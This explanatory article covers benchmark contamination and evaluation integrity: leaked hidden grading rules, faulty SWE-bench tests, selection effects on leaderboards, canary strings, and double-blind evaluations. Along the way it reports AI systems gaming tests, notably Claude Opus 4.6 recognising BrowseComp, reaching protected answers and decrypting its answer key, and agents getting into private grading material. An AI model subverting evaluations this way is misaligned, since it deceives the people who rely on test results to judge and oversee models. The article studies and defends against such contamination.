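Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) looked for such statements by Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Qin and colleagues report that the model presented hidden grading rules as part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. A lucky guess about what the tests require would not explain this, because the new instructions contradicted that guess.

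Qin and colleagues repeated the search on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt at each task and an automatic judge to identify hidden rules. While solving 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule on nine of them, and Kimi K3 did so on one. The difference is significant by the exact McNemar test, whether or not Kimi K3's one task was among the nine. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

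One of these tasks asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without specifying vocal ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges used in the hidden tests. This is weaker evidence than the edited task, because harmony textbooks give conventional ranges that a model might offer anyway. In another task, the model considered an extra step in a calculation, then skipped it because of a prohibition that wasn't in its instructions. Its answer passed the hidden test.

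According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The counts of stated rules can't show how much of that score depends on leaked information, because the model might have passed some of the tasks where it stated rules even without them, or used rules on other tasks without stating them.

### Leaks and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

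A leak helps a model more when the hidden tests require details that the task doesn't state. OpenAI found many such tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create in 2024. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks. Its o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests depended on details of the repair that the description didn't require. For example, one test requires a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so it rejects a correct repair that uses any other name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other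 seven had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, and the 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the whole test. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of the gap between 80.9% and 100% would then be due to the faulty tasks rather than the models' limitations.

A model that has memorized the original repair can pass even a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible, which added 6 percentage points to its score. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only". The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software project involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the knowledge gave it an advantage that the task's description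 didn't provide.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct repairs and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the published examples. All three models reproduced an original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced details of one task's description and the line numbers of its repair when given only the task's ID.

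OpenAI published examples of recall but not the share of tasks on which each model succeeded. The audit therefore shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but it can't be used to estimate how much this raised their scores.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks in it. Later checks by OpenAI and Cursor found that SWE-Bench Pro also has broken tasks, and that agents can look up fixes for its tasks.

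### Answers found online during a test

A tester can stop a coding agent from looking up solutions by restricting its internet access, as Cursor did. Terminal-Bench allows internet access, so its managers rely on records of what the agent did. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires these records for every successful attempt and gives zero credit if the agent found the solution online.

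BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, so the model needs internet access, but copies of the questions and answers are also online. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a list of blocked pages and a system that looks for cheating in the model's attempts. In March 2026, an improved version of that system found cases the original had missed. Anthropic also reported in an accompanying blog post that the model had recognized the test and reached protected answers.

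When several agents worked together, the new system flagged 11 more answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a loss of three of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions, so that correction may be slightly too large.

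## What public and private test sets each protect against

Outsiders can investigate a leak only if they have the test questions. Qin and colleagues needed the original questions to recognize them in a model's output, as did the readers who found reworded GPQA questions in the Soofi S data. Anyone can download a public set to rerun it, dispute an answer or work out why a model failed. But public questions can also end up in training data.

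A model can't memorize questions that never leave the tester's computers. But outsiders then have to trust the tester to write good questions, grade the answers correctly and report every result. For example, Epoch AI didn't revise FrontierMath's faulty problems until more than a year and a half after launch. Until then, people who used FrontierMath scores were relying on an answer key they couldn't inspect.

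Keeping the questions secret also does not prevent a third problem, selection. A developer can raise its published score without seeing the questions by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

### Picking the best of many scores

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which can answer 50% of a certain kind of question, and runs them all on a private test of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so some versions will score above 50% and others below. If the results are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 59%, which is 9 points too high.

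The table shows how much the best score overstates the truth on average when every version's true accuracy is 50%.

| Versions tested | 30 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 23 | 13 | 6 |

Scores from versions of the same model usually aren't independent, because the versions take the same test and tend to miss the same questions. If the scores have a correlation of r, selection acts only on the luck they don't share, so the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.75, the 9 points become a little under 5.

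The same thing happens on a public leaderboard even if every developer enters only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) call this the leaderboard winner's curse in *SOTA or Luck?*. The model in first place usually got there partly through ability and partly through luck, so its score tends to be too high. They estimate the excess by repeatedly drawing smaller tests from the questions and ranking the models again. Their correction assumes a fixed pool of models, so it can't account for versions that a developer tested but never disclosed.

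### Learning the answers from scores alone

Selection inflates scores more when a developer uses each score to decide what to try next. In 2015, the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme example. A contestant submits random answers to a hidden true-or-false test many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. On a 100-question test, this earns a score of roughly 70% after 100 submissions and more than 95% after 1,000. The contestant hasn't read any of the questions and would still get 50% on new ones.

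Theory explains why this works so much better than testing a fixed list of models. If a developer chooses k models before seeing any scores, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability that every score on an n-question test is within

√( ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n) )

of the model's true accuracy. For 1,000 questions, this margin is 5.8 points with 20 models and only 8.0 points with 10,000. When each submission depends on earlier scores, the error can instead grow in proportion to √(k/n), so a few hundred submissions can ruin a test of a few hundred questions.

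Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a defense the same year. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that developers may use the hidden data only through a differentially private algorithm, one whose output would hardly change if any single item were different. The main version compares a model's accuracy on the open data with its accuracy on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the open figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ, it returns the hidden figure with random noise added, and it gives only a limited number of these noisy answers.

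This defense suits large tests better than small ones. A single question changes the score on a 100-question test by one point, so the noise needed to hide its effect makes an already imprecise score even less precise. An alternative is pre-registration, in which the researcher fixes the whole plan in advance, as in the earlier plan for a 50-question test. Google considered pre-registration too restrictive for complex data analysis in general, but it works well for a single comparison between two finished models.

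Blum and Hardt designed a simpler system for leaderboards, called the Ladder. It announces a new best score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This keeps contestants from learning from tiny changes in their scores. In one version, the margin is based on the standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. But the guaranteed error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions. Ignoring constants, it is about 5 points for 10,000 questions and more than 20 for 100, so the guarantee is of little use on small tests, where selection does the most harm.

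### Why older competitions held up

In practice, checking results repeatedly against a hidden test set has usually done much less damage than the theory allows. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Contestants could check their progress repeatedly against one hidden set, and Kaggle then chose the winners by their scores on a second set, which it used only once. If contestants had overfitted to the first set, their scores would have fallen on the second. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

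The large size of the tests probably helped. If 1,000 independent entries all had a true accuracy of 50%, the best would score only 1.6 points too high by chance on a hidden set of 10,000 items, but 16 points too high on a set of 100. Entries to the same competition also tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect further, and most contestants were trying to build a better model rather than extract the answers. Models also kept nearly the same ranking on new images as on ImageNet's test images, which researchers had reused for years.

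According to Quanta Magazine, Hardt now regards AI benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws. The Kaggle results are reassuring about large tests, but they don't show that a developer can safely choose among dozens of model versions using a test of 50 or 100 questions.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known recent case of selection involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard with no fixed questions. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

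*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 private versions between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

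*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of how much luck could affect scores on LMArena. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since each interval extends about 20 points either way. But a developer who may discard the lower score can publish the noise as a gain. With two identical copies and this much uncertainty, the higher score would exceed the model's true score by about 6 points on average.

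The two sides disagree more about the effect of testing many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for the gain in its own simulation, roughly 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation drew scores from a normal curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this width determined the result. The simulation also mixed real differences between versions with luck. In LMArena's simulation, based on Arena data, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

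A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on how much luck can raise a score. After 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a model's rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, which roughly matches the uncertainty in the Cohere trial, it would score 25 points too high. Both errors are large enough to change a model's rank, but far below 100 points.

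As LMArena also says, the bias fades as new visitors vote after a model's release, but it fades slowly if the early votes still count. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to the original 3,000 would reduce an 11-point excess to about 7. When more than ten versions had been in testing at once, LMArena planned to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Discarding the votes used for selection would remove this bias immediately.

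Choosing the best version is harder to judge when the versions really differ. LMArena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. In reply to LMArena's initial response, Willison, a software developer and blogger, wrote that publishing only the winner encourages companies to game the system and hides how well their other attempts did. The version that does best on Arena may also be the one that best suits Arena's visitors.

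Singh and colleagues tested this idea by training models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mix from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't directly measure how human voters would respond, as LMArena points out. Still, it suggests that a model can benefit from learning what a test's prompts are like even when it has never seen the prompts it will face.

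Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would let readers calculate the likely excess.

### ARC-AGI's three levels of secrecy

The ARC Prize Foundation uses separate sets because one set can't be open for practice, usable with commercial models and completely hidden.

| ARC-AGI-3 set | Games | Who can see them | Results |
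|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | 100% by a program that replays human moves |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation, and companies whose models it tests | 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup |
| Private | 55 | The foundation | Reserved for competition entries that run offline |

The foundation reserves the private games for contestants who hand over their whole program. This protects the games, but it leaves the leading commercial models without a private score to compare with their semi-private one. The next section describes a double-blind trial that tried to avoid this kind of exposure.

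Scores on the private and semi-private sets usually come from very different systems. The winner of the foundation's 2025 competition, for example, ran under tight computing limits and scored 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark made of grid puzzles. That score is little help in judging whether larger models benefited from leaks in the semi-private set.

Even for a single model, a gap between public and private scores can be hard to interpret. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had solved 82.8% of 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 75.7% of 100 semi-private ones. A leak would also make the public score higher. But the 7-point gap has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it isn't statistically significant, and ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty.

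Even completely private questions can become less reliable when they are reused. In its report on its 2024 competition, the foundation noted that four competitions had used the same 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and estimated that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on them. If those scores had come from independent programs that all had a true accuracy of 50%, the best score would have been about 19 points too high by chance. The real entries differed in accuracy and were not independent, but the foundation still considered overfitting a risk, even though the contestants had never seen the puzzles.

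### Who could see FrontierMath

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to its problems, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known. Epoch AI's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open with the mathematicians, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

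In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. This didn't show that the first result depended on leaked answers, because the released model was different from the preview, OpenAI might have given the preview more computing power, and the two tests used different selections of problems.

Even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the test, owning the questions and answers let it score as many versions of a model as it liked. If it tested 20 versions on 300 problems, each version had a true accuracy of 25%, and their results were independent, the best score would be almost 5 points too high on average. Agreeing not to train on a test doesn't prevent this inflation, so a developer would also need to limit or disclose how often it runs the test.

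The 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks and the 20 Tier 4 problems withheld from it guard against both dangers. However, they are closer to semi-private than private, because Epoch AI has to send the questions to OpenAI's servers to test OpenAI's models on them.

The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The later score comes from the revised problems, so corrected answers may explain part of the rise, but sampling error can't explain the rise as a whole. Two or three right answers out of 48 make a true accuracy above 17% very unlikely, while 97.6% on a test of this size means the model missed only one problem.

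OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain the result either. Tier 4 originally had 48 unpublished problems, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 out of 41 or 41 out of 42. If Epoch AI's revision only corrected or removed problems, at least 13 of the 20 withheld from OpenAI remain. GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least 12 of those, or 92%, even if its one miss was among them. The held-out results weren't very informative when GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of the 20 problems, but they became so once a model solved nearly all of them.

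### Why private tests still saturate

Tier 4 became saturated although almost nobody could see its questions. Keeping questions secret doesn't make them harder, so an uncontaminated test still stops distinguishing between the best models once they can all solve it.

Akhtar and colleagues treated saturation as something that secrecy might prevent. They took the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each benchmark and divided it by the gap's standard error to get R. Their saturation index is

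exp(−R²)

which approaches 1 as the top scores become indistinguishable. On MATH-500, the top five models were within 1 point of each other and the standard error was 3.4 points, giving an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

Larger tests look less saturated partly because of the formula itself. If MATH-500 had 100 times as many questions and the models' scores stayed the same, its index would drop from 0.92 to 0.42. This is reasonable, because a larger test can separate models with closer scores. But it means that the lower saturation of larger tests is not independent evidence that developers find them harder to master.

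Comparing 56 public benchmarks with 4 private ones can reveal little about the effect of secrecy on saturation. Even if all 29 of the highly saturated benchmarks had been public, the result most favorable to secrecy, the difference would not have been significant (p = 0.11 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). If two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of private benchmarks in general that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%.

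Comparing the index values directly uses more information than counting saturated benchmarks, but four private benchmarks are still very few. Patel and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that private test sets offer "no protection". It is safer to conclude only that secrecy alone doesn't guarantee a benchmark will stay useful for long, which Tier 4 illustrates more clearly.

Even a much larger study of saturation wouldn't show whether private test sets prevent contamination. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit leaks, yet its saturation index was 0.99, with the best models scoring around 79%. Contamination can also make a benchmark look less saturated. If five models are tied and one developer trains on the questions, that developer's model may score well above the others, which would lower the index.

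### What clean public and private sets look like

A direct check for contamination compares a model's results on public and private questions. Patel and colleagues built GIM with 615 public problems and 205 private ones for this purpose. Across 47 combinations of models and settings, ability estimates from the two sets correlated at 0.97, and no model showed the consistent advantage on public problems that a leak would produce.

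Training on the public problems could not have raised any model's score, because all 820 problems were private until after Patel and colleagues had tested the models. The correlation between public and private scores is also a weak check in general, since it would stay at 0.97 if every model gained the same amount on the public problems.

The result is more useful as a baseline for how far apart the two estimates can be without any leak. The median difference was about 0.13 units on GIM's ability scale, and 5% of the differences were above roughly 0.45. On a typical question matched to a model's ability, an increase of 0.45 units would raise the expected score from 50% to 61%. Patel and colleagues also estimated every problem's difficulty before publication, so later leaks can't have distorted those values.

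They plan to flag any model whose two estimates differ by more than two standard errors. Their published confidence intervals, which are probably too narrow, put that threshold at about 0.12 units. This is less than the median difference between clean sets, so it would flag more than half of the models and settings they tested, even though none had seen any of the problems. A threshold based on the differences that clean models showed would be closer to 0.45, but it would miss smaller leaks.

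A second benchmark had a much larger gap at the start. *The AI Productivity Index* (Benchek, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 400 hidden tasks from banking, consulting, law and medicine, and on 100 tasks being released publicly. Nine of the ten models scored lower on the public tasks.

| Model | 400 hidden tasks | 100 public tasks | Public minus hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 65.7% | −1.3 points |
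| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.3% | 65.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.1% | 54.7% | −8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3% | 45.4% | −11.9 |

The ten original models averaged 6 points less on the public tasks than on the private ones, whereas a leak of the public tasks would have raised their public scores. The public tasks were probably harder for most models, and the two sets differ in other ways, such as the number of source documents and grading criteria per task. If a later model scored 60% on both sets, the equal scores could therefore conceal a leak worth several points. The original gaps also varied by 13 points between models, so it is difficult to say what an uncontaminated model's gap should be.

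### How large a gap has to be

If a builder divides the questions at random, a model with a true accuracy of p on both sets has a gap with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) × (1/n(public) + 1/n(private)) )

The table uses a public set of 500 questions and a model that answers about half of them correctly. The required gaps are somewhat smaller for models that score closer to 0% or 100%.

| Private questions | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected 80% of the time |
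|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 32 points |
| 50 | 15 | 21 |
| 100 | 11 | 15 |
| 200 | 8 | 12 |
| 500 | 6 | 9 |

Most of the error in the gap between a model's public and private scores comes from the smaller set. With 50 private questions, even an unlimited number of public ones would only reduce the smallest significant gap from 15 points to 14. With a 5% threshold, about two of 47 uncontaminated models would have a significant gap by chance.

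Only a very large leak would produce gaps like these. If a fraction f of the public questions leaked and the model always gets those right, its public score rises by f(1 − p), where p is its true accuracy. When p is 50%, a 21-point gap means that 42% of the public set leaked. A leak of a quarter of the public questions would raise the public score by 12.5 points, so comparing it with the score on a private set of 50 questions will usually not reveal the leak.

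When questions are randomly divided between the public and private sets, a significantly higher public score is good evidence that something helped the model specifically on the public questions. It doesn't show whether the developer trained on them deliberately, collected them from the web by accident or used them to choose among versions. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that nothing did. Tuning a model to the general style of the test can raise both scores, and choosing among versions by their private scores can raise the private score alone. If a developer used a 50-question private set to choose the best of 20 equally good and independent versions, the chosen version's private score would be about 13 points too high on average, enough to hide a leak that raised its public score by the same amount.

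## Ways of keeping test questions out of training

Comparing public and private scores often fails to reveal a leak, so test builders also try to prevent leaks. Some of their methods leave fewer usable questions, and others make the questions harder for outsiders to check.

### Marks that tell developers to skip a file

The easiest safeguard is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's builders put in each of its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, the collection that BIG-Bench Hard was drawn from. Builders of many later benchmarks reused BIG-bench's string so that developers who already filtered for it would also remove the new benchmarks, even if they had never heard of them.

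This works only if developers look for the string and the string stays with the questions. Someone who quotes a single question on a forum will usually leave out the string.

Several models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can write out BIG-bench's canary string. The string is too long to guess, so each model was trained on at least one document containing it. That document may not have included any test questions, because blog posts about AI testing also contain the string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, but reciting the string isn't enough to support that.

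Google's Dave Orr confirmed that the company searches for the contents of the tests instead of filtering on the canary string, according to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method because it can catch a question wherever people discuss it, even without a canary. But Google can only search for benchmarks it has thought of. The two methods catch different leaks, and the commenter would use both.

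According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. For longer questions, it compared runs of 20 tokens and removed documents with more than 40% overlap. It also removed documents containing canary strings, but the finished model can still recite BIG-bench's canary string.

Light rewording is enough to get past the second rule. If someone copies a long question but changes one token in every 30, only a third of its 20-token runs still match the original, which is below the 40% limit.

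Anthropic found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had stayed in the training data. One problem from the 2025 exam asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model's working led to 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization. It suggests attaching canary strings to the answers models produce during tests as well, since those answers can also end up online.

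Anthropic names Terminal-Bench as a benchmark with canary strings, which developers can use to filter test files out of training data. Yet Kimi K3.1's output included rules found only in Terminal-Bench's hidden tests. Kimi's developer may not have removed files containing the string, or the rules may have reached the training data in files that lacked it.

### Encryption, passwords and licenses

In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues urged researchers to encrypt test data before release instead of posting it in plain text, and to add a license that forbids redistribution. The builder can publish the key beside the file, because the aim is only to stop web crawlers from collecting readable questions. The test keeps all its questions, and anyone can decrypt the file to check them.

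Putting test questions behind a password can also help keep them out of training data. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that its crawler skips pages that require a password or sign-in. But one person with access can repost the questions in plain text. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that questions from restricted benchmarks can also reach a model through datasets that combine other datasets, or through text written by another model that was exposed to the questions.

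Encryption also offers less protection against agents that can write and run code. Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's answer key, according to Anthropic's report, quoted in chatainews' *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026).

A license works only if people read and obey it, and outsiders can rarely detect a breach when a developer keeps its training data secret. A license also does little to prevent accidents like the mislabeled GPQA questions in the Soofi S data.

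### Questions newer than the model

A question written after a developer collected its training data can't be in that data. For example, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad opened on March 21, after the training cut-off of Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). Opus 4.8 scored 96.7%, up from 69.3% for the previous version.

The timing rules out training on the exact problems, but not on similar older ones, which also existed for some of the 2025 AIME problems. The Olympiad also has only six problems, so the 27-point improvement amounts to about one and a half problems.

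Questions too new to be in one model's training data may be in the next model's. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has a knowledge cut-off of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Its training data may therefore include the March Olympiad, and only about two months of newer contests were available to test it at launch.

Some benchmarks regularly add new questions to reduce the chance that models have trained on them. LiveBench draws many of its questions from recent material, such as new papers and contests. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so an evaluator can score each model only on problems newer than its training data. MathArena uses problems from new mathematics contests. Other projects generate questions automatically. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe one, AntiLeakBench, which builds questions from recently changed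 facts.

Renewal leaves the newest models with the fewest usable questions. Suppose a benchmark adds 25 questions a month, and the evaluator scores each model only on questions published after its cut-off. For models that can answer 80% of such questions, the margins of error are:

| Time since the model's cut-off | Usable questions | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25 | ±16 points |
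| 2 months | 50 | ±11 |
| 6 months | 150 | ±6 |
| 12 months | 300 | ±5 |

Comparisons over time are even less precise. If one model takes only the January questions and another only the June questions, the margin on the difference between their scores is about ±22 points. Even a real improvement from 80% to 95% would usually not be statistically significant. The margin also doesn't include any change in difficulty caused by a change in the authors' standards, which may have made the June questions harder.

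Retesting the older model on the June questions removes the difference in difficulty. It also narrows the margin of error to about ±18 points if the models disagree on 20% of questions. But it means paying for another run, and the developer may have withdrawn the older model by then.

Renewing a benchmark's questions lets outsiders eventually check them for mistakes, because the builder can publish each batch with its answers once it is too old to use.

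### Questions generated from templates

A program can fill templates like those of GSM-Symbolic with new names and numbers and calculate the correct answers. The builder can then produce a new test for every evaluation with almost no work, and memorizing the answers to one version doesn't help a model with the next.

The template can still leak. A developer who has it can generate thousands of practice problems, and a model trained on them may learn the one method they require without getting better at mathematics in general. Simpler alterations, such as shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question or renaming parts of a program, are also becoming less effective. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence that models have already trained on text altered in these ways.

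Extra questions from the same templates also add little information. With Qiu's correlation of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, even a million questions from 30 templates would give no more information than about 41 independent ones (30/0.74). But reusing templates keeps the difficulty fairly steady between tests, which helps with comparisons over time. Builders can get some of both benefits by keeping the templates private and regularly adding new ones.

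### Publishing questions that models can't learn from

In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed publishing tests in a form that models can answer but can't be trained on. Their method relies on how transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text.

When a transformer processes a prompt, each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which the model stores in a cache. To begin its answer, the model needs only this cache and the last token's output from the second-to-last layer. Ordinary training needs the tokens themselves, because the model learns by predicting each token and comparing its prediction with the real one.

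For each question, the builder would therefore publish three things:

- the keys and values from every layer
- the last token's output from the second-to-last layer
- the correct answer in plain text

Different models use different internal numbers, so the builder would prepare the files for one widely used "anchor" model. Evaluators would then translate them for the model they want to test. One method matches the two models' weights. Another describes each text by its similarity to a shared set of 100 to 500 sample texts. Both adapt techniques from other uses, and Al-Lawati and colleagues don't report a trial of the complete system.

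An imperfect translation would affect the scores. If it lowered one model's score by three points and left another's unchanged, the ranking would partly measure how closely each model resembles the anchor. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking for this by running existing benchmarks in both original and translated form.

The files would be large but manageable. For Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 gigabytes, but compression can reduce that to about 350 megabytes. At that compression rate, 200 questions of 200 tokens each would need about 140 megabytes.

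Keeping the questions secret is a bigger problem. Researchers have already recovered prompts from caches, although the attacks work much less well on many newer models. It may be easier to add an instruction to repeat the question, since a model that can use the cache to answer a question might also be able to write it out. A developer who wanted to cheat could also train the model to produce the published answers from the caches. The format would therefore be better at preventing accidental training than deliberate training.

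The proposal also doesn't suit most tests of agents, where each action changes what the agent sees next. Readers could check only a sample of the questions for errors, which the builder would publish in plain text.

### Contracts and third parties

To test a commercial model on private questions, an evaluator normally sends them to the developer's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) notes that evaluators have long relied on contracts and promises not to log the questions to keep them confidential. These measures don't reduce the number of questions, but the evaluator can't verify that the developer kept its word or that nobody saved a copy by mistake.

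A trusted third party can hold both the questions and the model. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe TRUCE, a 2024 system in which either the owner of the questions hosts the model or both sides send their material to a secure computer. Developers rarely let the owner of the questions host a leading model, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are among their most valuable secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues say in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

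Third parties that run benchmarks can also restrict who publishes results. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published 1,200 demonstration prompts for AILuminate, its safety test of more than 24,000 prompts. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial test results. This rule prevents misleading claims about scores but also keeps outsiders from publishing their own checks.

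Questions also need secure storage, because in 2026 AI agents got into private grading material.

### The double-blind trial of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google and four other organizations announced a test in which Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company running the computer can't read it.

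Trask and colleagues explain how the two sides can trust the same enclave. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running on it. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of the software it has agreed to, and uploads its files only if the two fingerprints match. The program runs after both sides have approved it and decided who will receive the results.

Google doesn't want to reveal all the code that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the prompts and send them out. In the full design, the hidden code may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading all of it.

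The trial tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model, on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed, and covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI systems, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

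The 2026 trial was the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The model was GPT-2, and the test was a five-row sample of a biology dataset. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated both trials.

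It fell short of the full design in three ways. Google's model used some proprietary code that the evaluators could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list, which AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint. And Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running.

An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. Here Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so the evaluators had to place some trust in the company they were hiding the prompts from. Their protection was still stronger than a contract alone.

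The trial shows that a developer and an evaluator can run a commercial model on private questions without either giving the other its model or questions in readable form. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia's measurements, put the computing overhead below 5%, and found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review. Larger models will need many connected processors, a setup the trial didn't attempt.

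Outsiders can't judge the test results. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score became public, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The technical report doesn't give the number of prompts either. Secure hardware can't make a small sample more informative. If a model gave no harmful answers to 100 independent prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

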